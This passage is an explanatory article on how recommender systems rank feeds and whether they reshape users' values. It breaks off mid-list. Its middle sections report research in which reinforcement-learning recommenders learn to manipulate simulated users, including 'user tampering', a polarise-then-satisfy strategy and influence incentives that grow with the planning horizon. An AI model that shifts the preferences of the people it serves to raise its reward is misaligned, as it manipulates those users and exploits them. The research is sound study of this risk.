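# Recommender systems and the reshaping of users' values and preferences

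## How recommender systems infer what people want

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees from a collection too large to look through. Recommenders fill the feeds on Facebook, TikTok and X, and choose the next video on YouTube, the films Netflix suggests and the products Amazon suggests. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) traces them to the collaborative filtering programs of the 1990s, which looked for patterns across users, such as people who liked one film also liking another. Unlike a search engine, a recommender does not need a query, so it has to estimate what the user wants, mainly from what that user and similar users did before. Researchers disagree about whether such systems only serve people's wants or also change them, and about whether they create conflict between what people want in the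 moment and what they care about on reflection.

In *Recommended Selves* (2026), the philosopher Étienne Brown imagines a viewer scrolling down a feed, skipping one video and stopping at the next for twelve seconds. The feed will probably then show more videos like the second. The viewer may enjoy such videos, or may have stopped only because this one was garish and have no preference either way. They may think it a waste of time and wish they had been shown the skipped video instead, or wish they had been shown neither. They may have stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking, or have watched in anger and want nothing like it again. Watch time alone can't distinguish these six cases. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, adds the case of someone who finishes a video to check whether it is true.

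### From millions of items to one feed

Platforms keep their code private, but the general design of their recommenders is known. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed it from company blog posts, papers by platform staff, journalism and leaked documents, and found the same four stages on nearly every platform.

1. **Moderation.** Automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them for a lower place later on. This usually happens once, for all users alike.
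2. **Candidate generation.** A fast, rough method cuts the remaining stock, which may run to millions of items, to about 500 that might interest this user. Where people follow accounts, the candidates can simply be new posts from those accounts. Where they don't, as on Netflix, a small model often stands in for the larger one that does the ranking.
3. **Ranking.** A larger model gives each candidate a score, and the software sorts the candidates by score.
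4. **Re-ranking.** The software adjusts the order so that the feed works as a whole. Ranking scores each item separately, so ten posts about one scandal could otherwise fill the top ten places. Instagram's Explore page, for instance, applies a penalty to successive posts from the same author.

Re-ranking a feed for variety is often still a way to pursue attention. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) points out that a repetitive feed may hold people's attention better today but tire them over months, so variety can help long-term engagement.

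Stray and colleagues define "engagement" as user behaviour that occurs in the normal course of using a platform and that people believe correlates with value to the user, the platform or another party. Clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time all count.

To rank posts, recommender systems use people's behaviour to estimate what they want. Machine-learning models trained on past engagement predict how likely a user is to like, comment on or share a given post. Brown, drawing on the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, explains that most social media recommenders base these predictions largely on how similar users responded to similar posts, and that behavioural history matters most in deciding which users count as similar. Insurers use the same kind of reasoning when they set a driver's premium using the accident records of other drivers of the same age.

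A formula then turns the predictions into one number. Engineers at some platforms call it the value model, though "value" here means only a score. Brown prints a simplified version, which he takes from Thorburn and colleagues:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Value} ={} & 1\cdot\Pr(\text{like}) + 3\cdot\Pr(\text{comment}) + 10\cdot\Pr(\text{share}) + 4\cdot(\text{expected dwell time}) \\
& - 6\cdot\Pr(\text{fake account}) - 7\cdot\Pr(\text{low-quality news}) - 10\cdot\Pr(\text{clickbait})
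\end{aligned}
$$

Dwell time is the time a user spends looking at the item. The weights are illustrative and belong to no particular company.

Some invented probabilities show how it works. Suppose a calm post has a 0.10 chance of a like, 0.01 of a comment and 0.01 of a share, while an infuriating post has chances of 0.03, 0.12 and 0.02. Leave out dwell time and the penalties:

- Calm post: (1 × 0.10) + (3 × 0.01) + (10 × 0.01) = 0.23
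- Infuriating post: (1 × 0.03) + (3 × 0.12) + (10 × 0.02) = 0.59

The infuriating post is less than a third as likely to earn a like, and it scores more than twice as high. Expected comments alone give it 0.36, more than the calm post's whole total, and nothing in the sum separates a grateful comment from a furious one. No term in the formula refers to anger. (Researchers who audited the feed of X, formerly Twitter, have tested whether a real ranking behaves this way.)

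The result depends on the weights as much as on the predictions. If a like counted for ten points instead of one, the calm post would lead by 1.13 to 0.86. Penalties can also change the order. On the original weights, if a classifier gave the infuriating post a 6% chance of being low-quality news and the calm post no chance, a penalty of 0.42 would lower the infuriating post's score to 0.17, putting it behind the calm post.

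Companies have to decide how much weight to give each signal, such as a comment. According to Thorburn and colleagues, some set the weights by judgement and others let an algorithm tune them towards a single larger goal, such as keeping users from leaving. Weights can be negative, as for a click on "See Fewer Posts Like This". They also need updating when the design changes. If designers enlarge the like button, more people press it, and each press is weaker evidence of what they want. Weights can also depend on whose interests the ranking serves. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a ranking built to serve the people who make the videos. Its designers raised the weight on likes and comments and lowered the weight on watch time, because creators can see likes and comments but not how long anyone watched.

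No major platform ranks on engagement alone. Writers in Lawfare, several of whom work on Instagram's policies and so have a stake, say that ranking also draws on freshness, relevance and users' answers to surveys. Facebook has asked people whether particular posts were worth their time, and YouTube asks for ratings of past recommendations. Since only a tiny fraction of users see such a question, companies commonly train a model to predict everyone else's answers from their behaviour.

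### What a choice reveals

When recommender systems infer what people want from what they do, they rely on what economists call *revealed preference*. A *stated preference* is what people say they want when asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces the idea of revealed preference to Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preference through choice, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version, a person who picks X from a set that also contains Y thereby counts X at least as good as Y. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires these choices to be consistent, so someone who has picked X over Y must not later pick Y over X when both are available.

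The economist Amartya Sen objected in two papers, *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and *Rational Fools* (1977), that choices alone do not show what a person prefers. Standard theory uses a single ranking of the options to describe a person's choices, interests, welfare and idea of what ought to be done, but these need not coincide. Brown gives the example of a smoker lighting a cigarette, who may be enjoying an earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. An onlooker cannot tell which. Sen held that finding out requires other sources, such as introspection and discussion.

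In Sen's best-known example, a guest declines the last apple on the table so as not to look greedy, but takes one when there are several. Under the weak axiom, these choices are inconsistent, yet Osmani explains in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* that the guest wanted both times to eat an apple and to be polite. The example is especially relevant to feeds because the recommender selects the options. A platform learns what a user picks from the options it shows, but much less about what the same user would pick from a different set.

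There are also more basic measurement problems. Dwell time varies with whether an item was the first one a person clicked in a list. If older people read more slowly, a formula that rewards dwell time will overrate their satisfaction. Stray and colleagues add that bias, missing information, coercion and lowered expectations can all make people's behaviour differ from what they would prefer.

Revealed preference is still useful. Some philosophers of economics hold that economists often have good reason to leave the causes of choice unexamined, and a company that only wants to forecast clicks can do the same. Sen's objection applies when someone treats the forecast as a finding about what the user wants. Stated preferences do not settle everything either, since people may construct an answer on the spot, and the wording of the question can sway them.

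The distinction between first-order and second-order desires explains how one person can want two opposite things. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do or have something, such as to keep scrolling. A *second-order desire* is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want to scroll. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Harry Frankfurt, 1971) introduced the terms and contrasted an unwilling addict, who craves the drug but wishes a different desire would win, with a "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires moves him. If both used a feed late at night, a recommender might record the same behavior from each. Sen similarly proposed that people can rank their own possible preference rankings by asking whether they would rather have different preferences. Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design.

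*Values* are broader than either kind of desire. They are the general aims that a person endorses on reflection and uses to judge particular wants. A father who wishes he didn't want to scroll at dinner has a second-order desire. He has that desire because he values being present for his children.

### Four things that pass for a change of preference

Suppose a woman who watched cooking videos in January spends her evenings in June on political arguments. This shift has at least four possible explanations, and in only one of them did the feed change her preferences in the full sense.

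She may have learned something new in March, perhaps that the council plans to close her daughter's school. Trattner describes a clearer case, in which a person spends two weeks reading everything about a serious illness while a friend is being tested for it. When the results are reassuring, the person loses interest, though the feed may keep showing content about the illness. The person's reading changed because they had new information, while their underlying concern for the friend stayed the same.

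A user's choices may have changed since January because the recommender is offering her different videos. If it now offers six videos of quarrels for every recipe, she will watch more quarrels even if her taste has not changed. In that case, she would return to her January choices if the recommender offered her the January selection again.

Or she has a new habit of sitting down after supper, opening the app and watching whatever comes first, without much liking it. This case is harder to classify, because economists have long treated habit formation as one way in which preferences change. Still, a routine triggered by a time and a place differs from a want that she would act on anywhere. If she had only the routine and had to stop and choose, she might well choose the recipes.

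Finally, she may now prefer the quarrels, even though her beliefs and options are the same and she isn't acting out of habit. Or the change may go deeper, to her values, so that she judges her evenings, her friends and her vote by aims she didn't hold in January.

Click records alone can't show that a feed changed what people want or value, because they don't rule out other explanations. A study needs a comparison group with a different feed, preferably assigned at random, since people's tastes also shift with age, company and the news. Researchers then need to offer both groups the same options outside the feed, and measure what people believe as well as what they choose. They must test again later, once the routine of using the feed has lapsed. If the claim concerns values, they also need evidence of what people endorse and how they judge matters beyond the items on the screen.

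Even then, a sceptic can deny that tastes have changed. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes, together with changes in prices, income and information, could account for addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising. One can nearly always build such a model, but its assumptions can become as contrived as the shifts of taste they replace, and some changes are hard to explain this way. For example, news of a death may leave a sociable person with no taste for company. The news caused the change, but a preference for solitude does not follow logically from it. Researchers who find changed beliefs alongside changed choices therefore still have to check whether the beliefs account for the choices.

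### Whose wants

The scrolling father is in conflict with himself. People also conflict with one another, and a ranking formula has to handle both kinds of conflict with the same arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Plato and Bishop Butler likened a divided person to a state whose citizens disagree. In 1986 Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause showed that no rule can combine a person's separate rankings of the options, one for each thing they care about, into a complete and consistent overall ranking while also meeting four plausible conditions. A weighted sum avoids this impossibility by using the sizes of the numbers as well as their order, but whoever picks the weights must then decide how much each concern counts.

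A ranking serves users, the creators of posts, the platform and, in principle, everyone else whom the posts affect, and their interests can conflict. Stray and colleagues observe that free expression for one user can mean a threat to another, and that what entertains individuals this evening may leave a society worse informed. Their hardest case involves conflict within a person as well as between people. A platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, research indicates that dieting videos harm such people, and the user has asked for dieting videos. The request is a stated preference, and the viewing would confirm it as a revealed one. Better prediction will not settle whether the platform may or must overrule that preference, which is an ethical question. Researchers speak of *goal misalignment* when an AI system pursues an objective other than the one its designers or users intended,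 but here the designers and the user may not intend the same thing.

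## The view that recommenders profit from changing what users want

A recommender trained to maximise clicks can get more of them by finding items that suit the user. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that it can also get more clicks by changing the user, and that training for clicks pushes it to do so. Zach Freitas-Groff's *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) quotes the central passage, in which Russell writes that the way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because a platform can show predictable users items they will probably click. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this way. In his account, the user's mind is part of the algorithm's environment, which the algorithm learns to alter to increase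 its reward. Russell counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us* quotes him as saying that the algorithms aren't "particularly intelligent" but are important because they influence billions of people.

A recommender gets more clicks from a user whose interests are easy to predict. Suppose a woman is equally likely to want to read about any of ten subjects on a given evening. A recommender that guesses will be right one time in ten. If she comes to want the same subject on nine evenings out of ten, it will be right nine times in ten, and she will click much more often even though she wants to read no more than before.

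Extremism is only one possible route. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a platform may hold more content for some tastes than for others, and that strong tastes may produce more engagement than mild ones. Whatever the route, Russell's argument doesn't require anyone at the company to intend the result. It has four premises: what people see today affects what they want later, some wants yield more engagement than others, the training rewards later engagement as well as the next click, and the training is good enough to find the connection between what people see now and how much they engage later.

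Since 2020, computer scientists including Russell have expressed the argument mathematically and tested it in simulations. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase its total reward. The *optimisation horizon* is the number of future steps whose rewards count in training. A *myopic recommender* has a horizon of one, so its training counts only the immediate response.

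### Making the task easier

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe a recommender that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can score higher by learning to predict clicks better or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict. Moderate readers may leave a site full of inflammatory stories, which makes the remaining audience more uniform, or the readers who stay may acquire new interests. Only the second is a *preference shift*, a change in what a person wants.

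An incentive to change users can exist without affecting what the software does. Engineers often hide the incentive from the software, deliberately or by accident, by training it only on immediate results. Krueger and colleagues built a very small test of how reliably this works. An agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a whole point in the next round. An agent trained only on immediate reward should therefore never cooperate, and agents trained by a simple standard method almost never did.

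The researchers then added an outer layer of selection that ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often cooperated. The reward had not changed, but selection favoured learners whose past moves had left them in a good position. Q-learning, another common method, produced unwanted cooperation even without the outer layer. In three runs out of five, it settled on cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, although its settings gave future reward no weight.

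The same group built a toy news site. Users of several types arrive, the recommender picks the top article, and the reader's interest in that article's topic always rises. Because this drift is built in, the experiment could only show whether the training method made it larger. With the outer layer of selection, predictions improved sooner and readers' interests moved faster and further. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, the selected ones also caused more change when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. As a remedy, the researchers rotated the learners among copies of the environment so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the small tests but failed on the news site.

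### Polarise first, satisfy later

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, traced the causal route by which influence pays. They imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about campus politics. One is interested in politics, while the other saw friends in the cover photos. The click records match, yet the students will respond differently to an article on federal politics, so a model of the situation needs a variable for opinions that the platform never observes. Writing $A$ for a recommendation, $\theta$ for the hidden opinions, $S$ for the record of clicks and $R$ for the reward, one path runs

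$$
A_t \rightarrow \theta_{t+1} \rightarrow S_{t+2} \rightarrow R_{t+1}
$$

Today's recommendation changes a user's opinions, which affect how the user responds to tomorrow's recommendation, and that response determines the recommender's reward. If some change of opinion would raise the expected reward, then what they call "user tampering" is learnable. To determine whether a recommender has actually learned it, they compare its policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two policies ever differ, the recommender is exploiting user tampering.

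Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a recommender that makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user begins with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Articles from the opposing side make users more partisan, up to a ceiling of 75%. They took this effect, in simplified form, from field research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

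The Q-learning recommender learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leaning. In the second quarter, it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. For the rest, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more than before. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and it showed centrist articles to centrists, whom the simulated effect couldn't shift. It followed the same pattern with users who were not part of its training.

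A rough calculation shows how the middle phase can increase total clicks. Each right-wing article shown to the strong-left user loses about 0.3 of an expected click, so seven lose about 2.1. If those seven raised the user all the way to the ceiling, the last fifteen articles would gain 15 × 0.35, or about 5.3 clicks.

A much cruder recommender, which chose at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the manipulative policy when a safer one was nearly as good. But the comparison is flawed because the crude recommender also polarised its users slightly, by accident. Its ten random picks from three sources included about three articles from the opposing side.

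### When influence pays

An ordinary model of reinforcement learning, called a Markov decision process, has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change too. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* is

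$$
M=\langle \mathcal S,\ \Theta,\ \mathcal A,\ \mathcal T,\ \{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle
$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of states of the outside world and $\mathcal A$ is the set of actions open to the AI. $\Theta$ is the set of the person's possible "cognitive states", which include preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person judges an action. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition rule $\mathcal T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, so an action can change how the person judges later actions.

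Someone then has to decide which version of the person does the judging. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning generally count each click as it comes, from the user as he or she is at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward:

$$
U_{\mathrm{RT}}=R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0,s_1)+R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\dots+R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)
$$

where $H$ is the horizon. (They compare eight candidate objectives in all, and find each of them either prone to unwanted influence or too cautious.)

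Their main example concerns Bob, who starts with no taste for conspiracy theories. At each step the AI can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural state. Bob's judgement of each action depends on his state when it happens:

| Bob's current state | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---:|---:|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
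| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

If the AI never interferes, it gets a reward of 10 at every step, or $10H$ over $H$ steps. If it always shows conspiracy content, it gets $-100$ at the first step, because the natural Bob judges it, and 100 at every later step, because by then the influenced Bob is judging. The total is $-100+100(H-1)=100H-200$.

| Horizon | Never influence | Always influence |
|---:|---:|---:|
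| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influencing the user scores best at every horizon longer than two. The Bob example then has an *influence incentive*, meaning that every policy that scores best on the objective changes the user's preferences compared with doing nothing. This definition is broader than the causal one in Kasirzadeh and Evans because it also includes side effects, where the best policy changes people's preferences although the change contributes nothing to the score.

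However strongly the natural Bob objects to being influenced, a long enough horizon outweighs his objection, because the penalty applies once and the gain recurs. Even if he rated the first push at −10,000, influence would yield a higher total reward from a horizon of 113 steps, which a heavy user of a feed could reach in an evening.

Theorem 1 makes this general for a class of simple cases. The person has two possible reward functions, an original one $\theta_0$ and a changed one $\theta_\Delta$. Transitions are deterministic, the sets of states and actions are finite, a particular action in some reachable state turns the first reward function into the second, and there is no way back. Let $\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns in the long run, starting from world state $s$ and reward function $\theta$. Let $s'_\Delta$ be the state just after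 the influence, and $\Pi_0$ the set of policies that never influence. If, for some positive $\epsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ such that

$$
\bar r(\pi,s'_\Delta,\theta_\Delta)-\max_{\pi_0\in\Pi_0}\bar r(\pi_0,s_0,\theta_0)>\epsilon
$$

then maximising $U_{\mathrm{RT}}$ creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. In words, if the changed person can yield even slightly more reward per step than the original person ever could, a recommender that looks far enough ahead does best by changing them. The proof works like the arithmetic for Bob: the cost of bringing about the change is fixed, while the advantage grows by more than $\epsilon$ with each further step. (Bob himself falls outside the theorem, since he recovers whenever the AI leaves him alone.)

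None of this shows whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers to describe a personal trainer app that nudges a tired woman on a couch to exercise. She resents the nudge at first but is glad of it once she has the energy.

### Longer and shorter horizons

Carroll and colleagues show that keeping recommenders short-sighted, the simple remedy that Bob's case suggests, is only a partial one. A recommender's planning horizon affects its influence in three ways, and not all in the same direction.

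A shorter horizon is safer because a longer one allows more kinds of influence and gives the gains from influence more time to outweigh the initial losses, as they did with Bob. If it takes twenty steps to win someone over to a new cause, for example, a system trained on five-step episodes can't learn to do it.

Clickbait, by contrast, reduces later engagement. A misleading headline gets more immediate engagement than honest news but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. A myopic recommender picks clickbait because the later loss falls beyond its horizon. A recommender with a longer horizon takes that loss into account, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But this fix could also backfire. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical platform that lengthens its horizon to get rid of clickbait and thereby makes it profitable to slowly build an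 addictive habit in users.

There may be no single safe horizon length, even for one kind of influence. In one worked example, influence is impossible at a horizon of one step and possible but unprofitable from two to five. It increases the total reward from six to fifteen steps, but no longer does so at sixteen, because the changed person becomes less and less rewarding to serve. Lengthening the horizon also helps reveal only those harms that eventually reduce the reward. If a user becomes narrower or angrier but keeps clicking, that harm will not be counted at any horizon.

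### Measuring the shift before deployment

Two years before they published that theory, Carroll and colleagues proposed that platforms estimate a recommender's effect on preferences before releasing it. Their experiments used only simulated users, because real preferences can't be observed directly and the researchers needed to know the true preferences to check their estimates.

Their method starts by training a neural network to model users. They generated 10,000 histories, each recording the items on offer and the user's choices over ten steps, and trained the network on 7,500 of them. The network estimates a user's present preferences from the user's history. An assumed rule then converts those preferences into the probability of choosing each item, and training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices in the data. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they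 let it offer items to the model, sample a choice, add that choice to the history and repeat.

The forecast also needs a baseline. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare the recommender's users with people who could see all the available content and choose freely. As a substitute, they used people who receive random recommendations, and called the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". But random recommendations also influence users, and in the simulation they moved users in a different direction than the trained recommenders did.

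The distance between two courses of preference is

$$
D=\sum_t \mathbb E\left[(x_t^\pi)^{\mathsf T}u_t^\pi-(x_t^\pi)^{\mathsf T}u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]
$$

where $x_t^\pi$ is the item that the user picks under recommender $\pi$, $u_t^\pi$ is the preferences that the user then has, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the preferences in the comparison case. The product of an item and a set of preferences measures how much engagement the item yields under them. If someone's choices this week score 8 by their present tastes and would score 2 by the tastes they'd have had with a random feed, the distance is 6.

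The researchers trained recommenders with long and short horizons, with and without a penalty for moving people away from their initial and natural preferences. They scored each one's recommendations by the tastes that users ended up having, by their initial tastes, and by their natural ones:

| Tastes used for scoring | Myopic | Long horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long horizon, penalised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
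| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender got the most engagement but did worst by every other standard. It shifted users' tastes into one narrow range, where the content they chose would have had no value to them under their original preferences. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss that a platform would consider significant.

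The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the total reported in the table, so its having the highest total is weak evidence that it is good for people. The more useful result is that the method still worked without access to the users' true psychology. When the researchers trained both long-horizon recommenders only on the learned model and then scored them on the "real" simulated users, the penalised one got 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36.

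It is unclear how far this applies to people. The simulated users followed an economic theory in which people choose their preferences, and they shifted towards tastes likely to bring more engagement. With some tastes, they also chose less randomly, which made them more profitable. The researchers picked this set-up so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change users' preferences, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ.

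### Drift without a plan

The myopic recommender in that simulation also shifted its users' preferences in the same direction, but by less, even though it had no incentive to shape their future tastes. A simple drift model shows how this can happen.

Suppose a user has a 52% chance of clicking a politics video and a 48% chance of clicking a cooking video, and that each video shown raises the chance $p$ of a click on its subject by 5% of the remaining distance to 100%, to $p+0.05(1-p)$. A myopic recommender shows whichever subject currently has the higher chance of a click, which is politics. Each politics video raises that chance further, so the recommender keeps showing politics. After twenty videos, the user has an 83% chance of clicking on politics and still 48% on cooking, so the gap has grown from 4 points to 35. If the recommender had shown ten videos of each, the chances would have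 been 71% for politics and 69% for cooking, and the gap would have shrunk.

At every step, the recommender served the user's stronger interest. A recommender that planned twenty steps ahead would have made the same choices here, so an outside observer couldn't tell whether the shift in the user's interests was planned or just drift. The original 4 points might even have come from a few stray clicks in the first week.

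The argument depends on the assumption that exposure increases interest. If each video reduced interest in its subject by 5%, politics would fall below cooking after two videos and the feed would begin to alternate. Krueger and colleagues made interest rise with exposure on their news site because experiments had found that people believed a false story more readily if they had seen it before. But it is just as familiar for people to get bored with a subject, and experiments on real people are needed to find out which effect is stronger for a given subject.

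Preference drift weakens the case for short horizons as a safeguard. Krueger and colleagues note that a system with no incentive to change users' preferences does not necessarily have an incentive to preserve them.

### An incentive is not yet an effect

Freitas-Groff accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes, but doubts that it is happening now. He argues that making people more predictable is hard, so any accuracy today's algorithms could gain that way would be too small to distinguish from noise and much smaller than the gains from matching content to people's existing tastes. He also distinguishes changed preferences from new information. A recommender may well profit from introducing someone to a YouTube channel whose later videos they will reliably watch, but that viewer has only discovered something that suits their existing tastes. He reads Russell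 as claiming that algorithms change what people want even when people's information and surroundings stay the same, and asks for evidence of that.

In each of the simulations, the researchers programmed the simulated users to be susceptible to influence. The results show that standard training methods can find and use a way to influence users when one exists, which answers the objection that the idea is science fiction. They can't show that real people can be influenced this way, or how much a recommender would gain from it.

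The evidence on the narrower point about noise is mixed. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender learned to polarise its users even though this gained it little or nothing over a crude recommender. But they had chosen a form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, and their simulated world had only three sources and one kind of influence. The deep-learning versions that large platforms need lack that guarantee. The platforms' scale supports Russell's view, since an effect too small to notice in one person can still be detectable in data from a billion. But an effect just large enough to be profitable might be far too small to bring back fascism, and only field studies of attitudes can show how large it is.

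Defenders of the argument can also say that it is about where the technology is heading. On the toy news site, selection increased the shift in users only once the recommenders became fairly accurate, so finding no effect from a weak system would be poor evidence about a stronger one. This is a reason to measure early, but it doesn't support Russell's claim about damage already done.

Platforms have used reinforcement learning in their products. In 2018 Facebook described Horizon, its in-house system, which it applied to notifications. By 2022 YouTube, Meta and others had published work on recommenders trained this way, reporting significant gains in performance on real users. In 2023 engineers at a very large short-video service described training theirs to keep users coming back. It is unclear from these publications how much of any feed such systems control. As of 2024, Carroll and colleagues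 still listed as an open question whether deployed systems had learned harmful long-term strategies.

They add that a platform may have a long horizon without using reinforcement learning. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by its predicted effect on watch time over the whole session. Although such a recommender looks myopic because it simply picks the item with the highest prediction, that prediction covers everything later in the session, including the effects of the recommender's own later choices. Each time engineers deploy the system, collect new data and retrain it, they carry out one round of a standard reinforcement-learning procedure. If predictions were accurate and the audience stable, repeated rounds would lead to the same policy that a long-horizon system would learn. In practice, audiences change, predictions are rough, and filters and re-ranking interfere with the result. By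 2024 nobody had studied how much these complications reduce the influence of either kind of system.

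## The view that the harm lies in giving people what they want

Russell's argument depends on recommenders changing what users want. A different worry is that a system can work exactly as designed, give people what they want, and still cause harm, because people's wants conflict with their own values and with what other people want. Even a feed that changed no one's tastes could make it very easy for people to act on the tastes they least admire in themselves.

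Sometimes a system interprets a request correctly and the request itself is the problem, as when a chatbot writes an essay for a student who asked for one. In other cases, the system responds to only one of a user's conflicting wants because only that one appears in the data. Better data might improve a feed that misses what its users care about, but it would not solve the problem with the student's request.

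### Students who hand over their coursework

*An immediate danger from AI*, an essay by a professor on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins with students using AI to cheat. Professors set coursework to make students think about the material, but a student who gives it to an AI gets the grade without doing the thinking. This happens even though the AI has not malfunctioned or persuaded the student to do anything.

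The professor is happy for AI to write corporate boilerplate, but enjoys writing essays and so isn't tempted to outsource them. Many students, perhaps most, would rather have "an instant fake credential" and spend the time on other things. Their preference creates a conflict between two of the professor's commitments, the liberal view that it is good for people to get more of whatever they want and the perfectionist view that it is good for them to get more of what helps them become better people. The two views would agree if everyone valued their own development, but the professor fears that too many people don't.

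That is a harsh reading of the student. A kinder one is that most students do value education but give in to temptation, or fear that working honestly while their classmates cheat will hurt their job prospects. The professor isn't sure how to tell which reading is right, but suggests that students who are giving in to temptation might feel guilty, agree on reflection that a real education would be better for them, or accept rules that remove the temptation.

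The kind of harm depends on which reading we choose. A tempted student loses by their own standards, whereas one who doesn't care about learning has got what they wanted and has lost out only by a perfectionist standard. The essay's remark that once everyone has a digital assistant, "you soon learn what people really value" rests on the same inference from behaviour to values that Sen criticised. The kinder reading, in which the student is tempted, undercuts that inference.

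Other teachers' impressions fit both readings. Daily Nous' *A Philosopher’s Reflections on Teaching in a World with AI* quotes Troy Jollimore of California State University, Chico, who likens the technology to a magic bag that many students can't resist, even when they know using it is cheating. That sounds like temptation, although a student can know a rule exists without agreeing with it. Kumar (2025), in *You Don’t Need an AI Policy. You Need Two*, recommends one policy for classes where most students will exploit any shortcut and another for classes where most won't. If he is right that classes differ this much, each reading may be true of some students, though nobody in this discussion has measured how many.

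### What a click leaves out

The student at least made a request, whereas a feed relies mostly on behaviour that nobody meant as a request. Brown's argument about second-order desires starts from this fact about feeds.

Brown calls acting on desires that one endorses *volitional alignment*, and he treats it as one part of being authentic. His example of someone who lacks it is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wishes she were a painter. She wants to practise law enough to do it every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire, and an observer who saw only how often she worked would mistakenly think she was content.

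Recommenders observe users in much the same way. Brown says that, whatever the company intends, they undermine volitional alignment "by design" because they rely on behaviour. He adds that some of this behaviour, such as pausing for a few seconds at a flashy video, hardly counts as a decision.

His clearest illustration comes from *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* (Schuster and Lazar, 2024). A person may reliably click on headlines about what a 1990s star looks like now, yet wish they didn't, because they care more about being productive and well informed than about instant gratification. Their clicks record only their weakness for the headlines, not their wish to resist them.

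As it stands, this argument proves less than Brown concludes from it. If clicks revealed nothing at all about second-order desires, recommendations would satisfy those desires about as often as they frustrated them, by accident. To show that feeds systematically frustrate them, Brown also needs the desires that people disown to leave more traces than the ones they endorse. For clickbait this is plausible. A headline can win a click in half a second, while the wish to get some work done produces no click, and the best way to act on it is to close the app. For a feed of lectures or recipes it is less clear. Many platforms also use surveys, which makes the fault a matter of degree. (Brown himself thinks that feeds can help people understand themselves.)

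### Two selves in one session

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model mathematically when impulses distort the data and by how much. They begin with a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest is hoping someone will move it. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed the refill.

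Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform that wants only to make users happy but can observe only how long they stay. They assume this goodwill to show that the problem would remain even if companies didn't care about profit.

Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, which the paper labels system 1 and system 2. Four quantities describe a session:

- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
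- $W$ is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time one item takes.
- $q$, the *span*, is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
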